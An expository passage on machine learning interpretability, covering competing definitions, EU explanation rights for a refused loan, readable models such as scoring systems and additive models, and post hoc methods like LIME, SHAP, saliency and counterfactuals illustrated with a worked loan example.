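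Interpretability work is more actionable when the action it proposes is more concrete and when there is better evidence that the action helps. A procedure with implementation details, for instance, is more concrete than the statement "This could inform safety research." A 2021 paper described some layers of language models as a kind of memory that pairs keys with values. It recommended no specific action, but others later used the idea to build methods for editing a model and showed that these worked.

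Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, not only with each other. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. This is close to Krishnan's point that once researchers say what they want to achieve, the best method may involve no interpretation.

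Some researchers defend interpretability as basic science, since nobody yet knows which discoveries will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all research has to be actionable right away. Others think only safety should count, but Orgad and colleagues also include better performance.

A greater difficulty is that a false explanation can change decisions too. Suppose an explanation leads loan officers to overturn more of a model's refusals. They have taken a concrete action that they would not have taken otherwise, but only validation, here checking whether the additional borrowers repaid, could show whether the explanation had helped. The proposal also sets a standard for research rather than defining "interpretable", so the hospital could not use it to decide whether the word applies to its decision tree.

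### When trust is part of the definition

The claim that interpretability makes people trust a model suffers most from the lack of an agreed definition when an author makes trust part of the definition. Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, give interpretability two dimensions, comprehensibility and trustworthiness, and hold that a model needs both. They argue that a model, however understandable, has limited value if doctors do not trust it enough to use it.

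That is a sensible remark about what hospitals need, but it is a poor definition because, like IBM's definition of explainable AI, it makes the claim about trust untestable. If a hospital explained a model so well that doctors could predict its every output, but they still distrusted it, the model would not count as interpretable. Researchers could test whether people trust comprehensible models, but they would have to measure comprehension and trust separately.

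An experiment by Lahav and colleagues shows where such a definition can lead. They trained a neural network on the records of 30,389 heart failure patients to predict who would die within a year. An online system then showed 14 doctors different sequences of information about the network, such as its accuracy, its training data and simplified versions of it. The doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the system learned which sequences earned the highest ratings. Thirty machine learning experts tried to guess what would convince an average doctor and were often wrong.

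Lahav and colleagues' system learned which information raised users' confidence, although they describe this as learning what is interpretable to users. Doctors' ratings rose considerably when they could change a patient's features and watch the risk score respond. Ratings rose less when doctors also learned whether the patient had survived, although only this second piece of information bears on whether the prediction was right. The study had 14 doctors, and the results were not statistically significant. But nothing in optimizing for high ratings favors true information over flattering information. Lahav and colleagues call the second dimension "trustworthiness", although they measured it by asking doctors how confident they were, which would not show whether the network deserved that confidence.

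### One refused loan

Lawmakers and standards bodies have had to write rules without an agreed definition. Suppose a woman in Vienna applies for a loan, and the bank turns her down because her score is below its limit. The bank bought the scoring model from another company.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) had to interpret this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The scoring company later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It also told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

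An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and other scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead required the company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and the complexity of the model does not excuse the company from explaining. A national court could, however, accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

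A company could therefore break this rule by handing over a fully transparent model, but comply by giving a true post hoc explanation. Compliance doesn't depend on whether the customer trusts the model. The Court reasoned that people need to understand a decision to contest it.

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 judgment held that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further. It gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision about them, which for most credit scoring means the lender. This right applies even if a human makes the final decision, as *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out. The bank would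 have to explain what part the score played in the refusal and the main elements of the decision.

Article 13 protects the bank rather than the applicant. It requires the model's maker to supply instructions and design the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately. In July 2026 the EU postponed this duty for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, by amending Article 113 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 86 still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. For the 16 months between these dates, a bank may have to give its customers an explanation, although Article 13 does not yet require the model's maker to give the bank the information it needs. Even the bank's duty is uncertain in this period, because the EU also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

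NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its intended purpose. The bank would explain the score by describing how the model calculated it, and interpret it by telling the applicant what it implies about her chance of repaying. Ten of the 15 practitioners in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* used "interpretability" for something closer to what NIST calls explainability, so a seller and a buyer could easily misunderstand each other.

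NIST also lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system. This makes interpretability part of trustworthiness, the reverse of what Lahav and colleagues did. By NIST's definition, making a model more interpretable makes it more trustworthy in one respect, even if its predictions don't improve.

| Text | Who explains to whom | What the refused loan would require | Status in December 2026 |
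|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | The company responsible for the automated decision, to the applicant | A short, true account of how it used her data, perhaps including what would have changed the result | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank, to the applicant | The part the score played and the main elements of the decision, even if a loan officer made it | Applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules on what counts as high-risk do not apply yet |
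| AI Act, Article 13 | The model's maker, to the bank | A system and instructions that allow staff to interpret the score and use it appropriately | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| NIST's framework | Any organisation that adopts it, to its users | How the model produced the score, and what the score means for this loan | Voluntary |

Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that the model would have approved the loan if she had been ten years younger. Moshkovitz and colleagues give age as an example of a feature that makes such an explanation useless in practice, because nobody can change it. The explanation is useless as advice on getting a loan, but it may be the most useful thing the bank could tell her if she wants to contest the refusal as age discrimination.

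## Models simple enough to read

If "interpretable" means transparent, the direct way to make a model interpretable is to train one that people can read. The model is then its own explanation, so people don't need a separate explanation that might be false. Such models work best on tabular data, which has a row for each case and a column for each fact about it.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have devised hundreds of these systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an early one from 1928 that predicted who would violate parole. It gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", which shows that a model can be easy to read and still be unfair.

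Suppose the bank in Vienna had used the following scoring system, invented for this example, to predict whether the loan applicant would fail to repay:

| Fact | Points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −3 | −3 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 | Yes: +2 |
| Debts exceed half a year's income | +1 | Yes: +1 |
| Less than two years in current job | +1 | No: 0 |
| Savings cover three months' spending | −1 | Yes: −1 |
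| **Total** | | **−1** |

The bank converts a total *s* into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Her total of −1 gives 27%, so the bank refuses her if its limit is 20%. Without the missed payment, her total would be −3, which gives 5%, and she would get the loan. She can check every line herself, and if the bank's record of the missed payment is wrong, she knows to contest it.

In a modern scoring system, an algorithm chooses the facts and the points. The RiskSLIM algorithm, for example, searches for whole-number points from −10 to 10 that minimise the error on the training data plus a fixed penalty for each fact used. The search is hard because the points for each fact can take 21 values, which gives about 17 trillion combinations for ten facts. Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model is quicker, but according to Rudin the result tends to be less accurate. One of Rudin's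 medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

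1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the list predicts arrest. A 30-year-old with the same record meets none of the first three rules, so the list predicts no arrest. Anyone can see that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record, and object to that.

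CORELS minimises this quantity:

share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

In a decision tree, unlike a rule list, either answer to a question can lead to further questions. Older algorithms choose the questions one at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. Rudin warns that these algorithms may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the best small tree, which takes more computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

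### Additive models

Rules and points make predictions jump at a threshold, such as a 21st birthday. A generalised additive model can avoid this by using a curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each x is an input, such as age, and each f is a curve that turns the input into a score. β₀ is a baseline. E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death. The function g converts that probability into a total score, reversing the bank's formula. If every curve is a straight line, this is an ordinary linear model. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps.

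In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this kind on the records of pneumonia patients. Its baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the other terms add to zero, a 40-year-old has a risk of about 8% and an 86-year-old about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the older patient's risk to about 30% or more.

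### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues were returning to a problem from the mid-1990s. A large project had tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

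The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. But a model that had learned this pattern might have kept them out of hospital, and without that treatment their risk would have been much higher.

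The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. They knew of ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma column and retraining, but they abandoned the networks because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend against admitting them. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

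Two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern from the records of 14,199 patients, and its asthma graph made it easy to see. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the score. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

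Neither correction is perfect. Deleting the term treats asthma patients as if their risk were average, although it is much higher without hospital care. Redrawing the graph requires a number that cannot be estimated from the data. The graph also shows only what the model does, so readers need medical knowledge to recognise that asthma should not protect anyone from pneumonia.

Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for insurers, who need to predict what happens to patients under the care they actually get.

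### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users may not know which.

An opaque model's predictions are also hard to combine with information the model lacks. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula, to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks get 1% of these wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data.

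On the Broward County data, the short rule list above has error rates similar to COMPAS's. This is good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but weaker evidence against complex models, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. Rudin thinks the formula would be readable if its owner published it.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, and says that there is often no significant difference in accuracy when the data are tabular and the columns are meaningful. One possible reason is that many different models may come close to the best accuracy on a given data set. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that a large set probably contains a simple model. This hypothesis does not guarantee a simple model for any particular problem.

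Reading a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but the team made significant improvements by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Rudin suggests a law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are.

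### The cost in accuracy

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven additive models against seven common machine learning models on twenty data sets and found no strict trade-off. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 data sets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better, although neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs.

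Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are a harder comparison for readable models than neural networks are. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, and that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many inputs in combination.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared their additive model with other methods, including boosted trees, on 300 data sets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They also tested it on cases unlike those in its training data, by removing a whole region of the data before training and then testing on that region. Its score fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method, on 18 of 22 data sets. This matters for trust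 because a model in use will be given cases unlike those it was trained on.

But the model that Dimitriadis and colleagues used has terms for every pair of inputs. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, of which Caruana and colleagues used only ten. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that curves for single inputs alone did not do as well, so their good results come from a model that few people could read in full.

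Individual terms can be hard to read too. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that popular methods learn shapes for pairs of inputs that are too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike allows only one simple hump for each pair, and on six data sets this was nearly as accurate as the irregular versions.

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that take a table of known cases and predict new ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes them as state of the art but opaque. Their lead may be small. On four data sets, they typically gained less than one percentage point over well-tuned boosted trees (*Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models*, 2025). Miftachov and colleagues changed the last step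 of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The modified model did as well as existing ones on 55 data sets. Users can see which known cases counted most, but not how the network measured their similarity to the new case.

Even a small average loss of accuracy can matter, because one percentage point means 100 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 patients, and the loss on a particular data set may be larger. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods on 79 classification data sets and found no stable ranking. A hospital should therefore try several before concluding that readable models are not accurate enough.

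### Images, text and the clinic

These results do not extend to images and text. A pixel has no meaning on its own the way a blood pressure reading does, so even a short scoring system based on ten pixels would make no sense. For images, Rudin recommends neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training data. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they accurately describe that step. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are based on, but how they measure similarity is still hard to read.

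In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls such hybrids moderately interpretable and reserves "strong" interpretability for models such as regressions and decision trees. Grote doubts that strongly interpretable models can replace deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in clinical tasks where deep learning does extremely well. Deep learning also greatly outperforms other methods on language tasks.

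Grote prefers the moderate kind but finds little evidence so far that it helps clinicians. The main example is a network that compares breast lesions in mammograms with typical cases. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. It was unclear how the network compared with an unrestricted one, or whether it would reduce diagnostic errors. Grote would still choose a model whose workings are reasonably well understood and stable across hospitals over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. That choice depends partly on how much accuracy someone is willing to give up for stability.

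### What reading a model does not tell you

Whether a model is simple depends on who reads it. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven things at once. The loan applicant can check a five-line table, but the pneumonia model has 56 terms. Another model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts hospital readmission, has more than 4,000. For that model, they show the terms that add most to one patient's risk, but concede that the top six do not fully explain it. They also use graphs even for yes-or-no inputs, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers. Experiments have to test whether people understand small models better.

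Even a weight that someone reads correctly can mislead, as in Lipton's vaccination example, because it can change sign when someone adds an input. The weight for asthma could do the same. In these invented figures, most asthma patients receive intensive care:

| Deaths | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 45 of 900 (5%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Ordinary care | 30 of 100 (30%) | 108 of 900 (12%) |
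| All patients | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

A model without a column for treatment would give asthma a negative weight, since fewer asthma patients died overall. Adding that column would make the weight positive, since asthma patients died more often under either treatment. Both models would be easy to read, but a hospital could not use the second to decide on admission, because the hospital would not yet know which treatment the patient would get.

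*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that the patterns an additive model reveals also depend on the algorithm used to fit it. Rudin considers it an advantage to have many equally accurate models, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. That would help with asthma, where the experts' knowledge is more reliable than the data, but experts who are mistaken could reject a model that is right.

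## Explanations added to an opaque model

When no readable model is accurate enough, or an opaque one is already in use, people can add explanations of an opaque model's outputs without changing the model. Most of these post hoc explanations cover a single output. Many methods don't need access to the model's parameters, because they work by varying its inputs and recording its outputs.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, describes two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, as addressing the same question of why a patient received a particular prediction. That question can be made precise in several ways, which can lead to different answers even for a model simple enough to check by hand.

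Suppose a bank's loan model starts every applicant at 40 points. It adds 40 if the applicant has a steady job or savings or both, and subtracts 20 for a missed payment. The bank approves scores of 70 or more. Ana has a job, savings and a missed payment, so she scores 60 and the bank refuses her. There are eight possible applicants (the last column matters only for LIME):

| Job | Savings | Missed payment | Score | Weight in LIME's fit |
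|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes (Ana) | 60 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 80 | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 60 | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | No | 80 | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | No | 80 | 1/4 |
| No | No | Yes | 20 | 1/4 |
| No | No | No | 40 | 1/8 |

The simplest method changes one input at a time. Ana would still score 60 without her job, because her savings earn the same 40 points. She would also score 60 without her savings, and 80 without the missed payment. The method therefore assigns 0 to both the job and the savings, and −20 to the missed payment. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did the same with pictures, covering one part at a time to see which parts mattered for the classification.

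Both zeros are correct, but they don't mean that the job and savings are irrelevant. If Ana had neither, she would score 20.

### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

In LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues build the simple model, known as a surrogate, in four steps:

1. Describe the case by features a person can understand, each either present or absent. For a text these can be its words, and for a picture, patches of similar pixels.
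2. Make variations of the case by removing features at random, and record the model's output for each.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded outputs. The number that multiplies each feature, its coefficient, is the explanation.

The fit minimises this quantity:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

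Here f is the opaque model, g is the surrogate, and the sum runs over the variations z. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from z to the original case and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω(g) is a complexity penalty, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to rule out any surrogate with more than a chosen number of features.

For Ana, the fit can use all eight applicants instead of a random sample. Her weight is 1, and an applicant's weight halves with each input that differs from hers. (This is LIME's formula if D² counts the changed inputs and σ² is about 1.44.) The weighted average score is 66.7 for applicants with a job and 53.3 for those without, so the job's coefficient is 13.3. Comparing the averages is enough because applicants with savings make up the same share of the weight in both groups, as do applicants with a missed payment. The coefficient is also 13.3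 for savings, and it is −20 for the missed payment.

The 13.3 is a weighted average over applicants with savings, for whom a job adds nothing, and those without, for whom it adds 40. It also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and nothing about Ana or the model makes one size correct. If the weight fell to a quarter with each change, the figure would be 8, and if all eight applicants counted equally, it would be 20. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the figure approaches 0, the same result as changing one input at a time.

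Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the features used in the explanation may be unable to capture what the model responds to. If a model classifies sepia-toned pictures as retro, for example, no list of patches can express the tone of the whole picture. Second, a weighted sum may fit badly if the model is complicated even close to the case being explained. The loan surrogate gets even Ana's own score slightly wrong.

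### Shapley values: sharing out a difference

Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for a baseline. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with no job, no savings and no missed payment, who scores 40. Ana's score differs from that by 20 points, which are divided among her features.

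To share them, start from the baseline, add Ana's features one after another, and credit each with the change it makes. Whichever of job and savings comes first gets all 40 points. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order:

| Order in which the features are added | Job | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings, missed payment | +40 | 0 | −20 |
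| Job, missed payment, savings | +40 | 0 | −20 |
| Savings, job, missed payment | 0 | +40 | −20 |
| Savings, missed payment, job | 0 | +40 | −20 |
| Missed payment, job, savings | +40 | 0 | −20 |
| Missed payment, savings, job | 0 | +40 | −20 |
| **Average** | **+20** | **+20** | **−20** |

The general formula for feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score of someone who has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. When i is the job, S is empty in a third of the orders (adding the job changes the score by 40), savings alone in a sixth (0), the missed payment alone in a sixth (40), and both in a third (0). The weighted average of these changes is again 20.

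The number of sets doubles with each additional feature. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, although TreeSHAP, a faster exact method, works for models built from decision trees. For other models, software usually estimates the values from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP, a group of methods for estimating Shapley values. They considered explanations that give each feature a number and add up the numbers, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

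- The numbers add up to the difference from the baseline.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its number does not fall.

LIME's coefficients for Ana add up to 6.7 instead of 20, so they lack the first property. But Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style fit produces Shapley values with a particular set of weights. For the loan, the fit must be exact for Ana and the baseline applicant, and the other six applicants must have equal weight. The coefficients are then 20, 20 and −20.

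The proof does not determine the baseline. An applicant who has savings but no job and no missed payment scores 80. Ana scores 20 points lower than that applicant, and the missed payment accounts for the whole difference, while the job gets 0. If the baseline is instead the average score of all eight applicants, which is 60, the job gets +5, the savings +5 and the missed payment −10.

Someone also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Software usually replaces the feature's value with values from other people. It can draw them at random, which may create applicants who could not exist, or draw them only from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

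Lundberg and Lee tested whether Shapley values match how people assign credit. In one story, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together earned $5 because the best score was five. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. When 52 people divided the money, their answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other methods. The result supports using Shapley values to share credit, but people who ask about a loan may want to know something else.

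### Saliency maps: where the output is most sensitive

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Close to a given picture, they approximate the network's score for a class by a weighted sum:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

I is the picture as a list of pixel values, b is a constant, and w is the gradient at the picture being explained. The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. For a colour picture, it uses the largest absolute value among the pixel's colour channels. A single backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, so the method is very fast.

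A gradient needs inputs that can change by small amounts, and Ana either has a steady job or does not. Someone who wants a gradient for her must first extend the formula to values between 0 (no) and 1 (yes), for instance like this:

score = 40 + 40 × (j + s − js) − 20m

For Ana, the job j, the savings s and the missed payment m all equal 1. The gradient for the job is 40 × (1 − s), which is 0. The gradient for the savings is also 0, and the gradient for the missed payment is −20. A saliency map would show the −20 as 20, so Ana could see that the missed payment matters but not whether it counts for or against her.

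The zeros are an example of saturation, in which an input has already had its full effect. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with the function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1. Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by averaging each input's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the case, then multiplying that average by the change in the input. On the line from the applicant with none of the three features to Ana, the job's gradient falls steadily from 40 to 0, so its average is 20, the same as the job's Shapley value.

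### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. To find a counterfactual x′ for a case x, they minimise:

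λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from the real case. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

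For Ana, the nearest counterfactual changes only the missed payment, which raises her score to 80. Nobody with a missed payment can score more than 60, so no change to her job or savings could get her the loan.

Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on, so a factor it leaves out may still matter. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. According to the counterfactual for one black student with an exam score of 28.0, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that race affected the prediction. For the white students, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score, although the same network made their predictions.

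### Similar cases and influential ones

Other methods explain an output by showing examples from the training data. Suppose the bank's records include Ben, who has a job and a missed payment but no savings, and Carla, who has a job and savings but no missed payment. Ben scored 60 and the bank refused him. Carla scored 80 and got her loan. Each differs from Ana in one input, so they are equally similar to her by that measure. If the bank compares scores instead, Ben is the closer match because he and Ana have the same score.

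The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) reports that comparing raw inputs reveals more about the data than about the model. Many methods therefore compare cases by a neural network's internal values, or give more weight to the inputs that matter most to the model. Ben's case can show Ana that the bank treated someone like her in the same way. Carla's can serve as a counterfactual, and has the advantage of coming from a real applicant. But Ana may not see why the model treats two cases as similar. In the survey's example of two red, round objects, a person may notice the colour while the model responds to the shape.

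An influential example, by contrast, is one that affected what the model learned, whether or not it resembles the case. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. Influence functions estimate how the model's parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would change the model's error on the case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains how to read these scores. If the bank's model had learned its points from past loans, a positive score for Ben would mean that removing his record should make the model less confident in refusing Ana.

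### One refusal, several correct answers

| Method | Question about Ana | Job | Savings | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | What if only this were different? | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| LIME | Which weighted sum best imitates the model near her? | +13.3 | +13.3 | −20 |
| Shapley values | How should her features share the 20 points between her and someone with none of them? | +20 | +20 | −20 |
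| Saliency | How sensitive is her score to a small change here? | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that gets her the loan? | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| Similar case, by score | Whom did the model treat the same way? | Ben has one | Ben has none | Ben has one |

Every entry correctly answers the question in its row, but which one is useful depends on why someone asks. If Ana is thinking of leaving her job, she needs the 0, because her score would stay the same. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank rewards steady work would find the 20 more useful and the 0 misleading. Ana would be wrong to read the 20 as the points she would lose by leaving.

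### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers were not comparable between methods. They instead compared which features came top, in what order and with which sign. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

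Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, including the share of top features that two explanations have in common and the share that also have the same rank in both. They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model) and four gradient-based methods.

One test used a neural network trained on records of 4,937 defendants, with seven inputs each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

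On pictures, how well two methods agreed depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both used patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture, scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

On the defendants' data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad but disagreed with Integrated Gradients. Some of that disagreement probably arises because the plain gradient measures sensitivity at one point, whereas Integrated Gradients divides a difference from a baseline among the inputs. In the loan example, the plain gradient gives Ana's job 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 20.

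Methods that explain a model's outputs through its training data also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 of them on seven language models. Each method used one of four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal values, a separate model's measure of similarity, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind agreed moderately on which training documents mattered, but agreement was low between methods that used different kinds.

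### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The participants often favoured KernelSHAP and rarely chose a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. In about a third of cases, they said that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent, and in another third, that one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

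Of these participants, 14 had met disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five described no way of settling them. Krishna and colleagues report that these 12 people, 86% of the 14, used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. The other two mentioned measuring how well the explanations matched the model.

Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because people often want an explanation to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but a false explanation listing religious words would have seemed more intuitive.

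### What to do about disagreement

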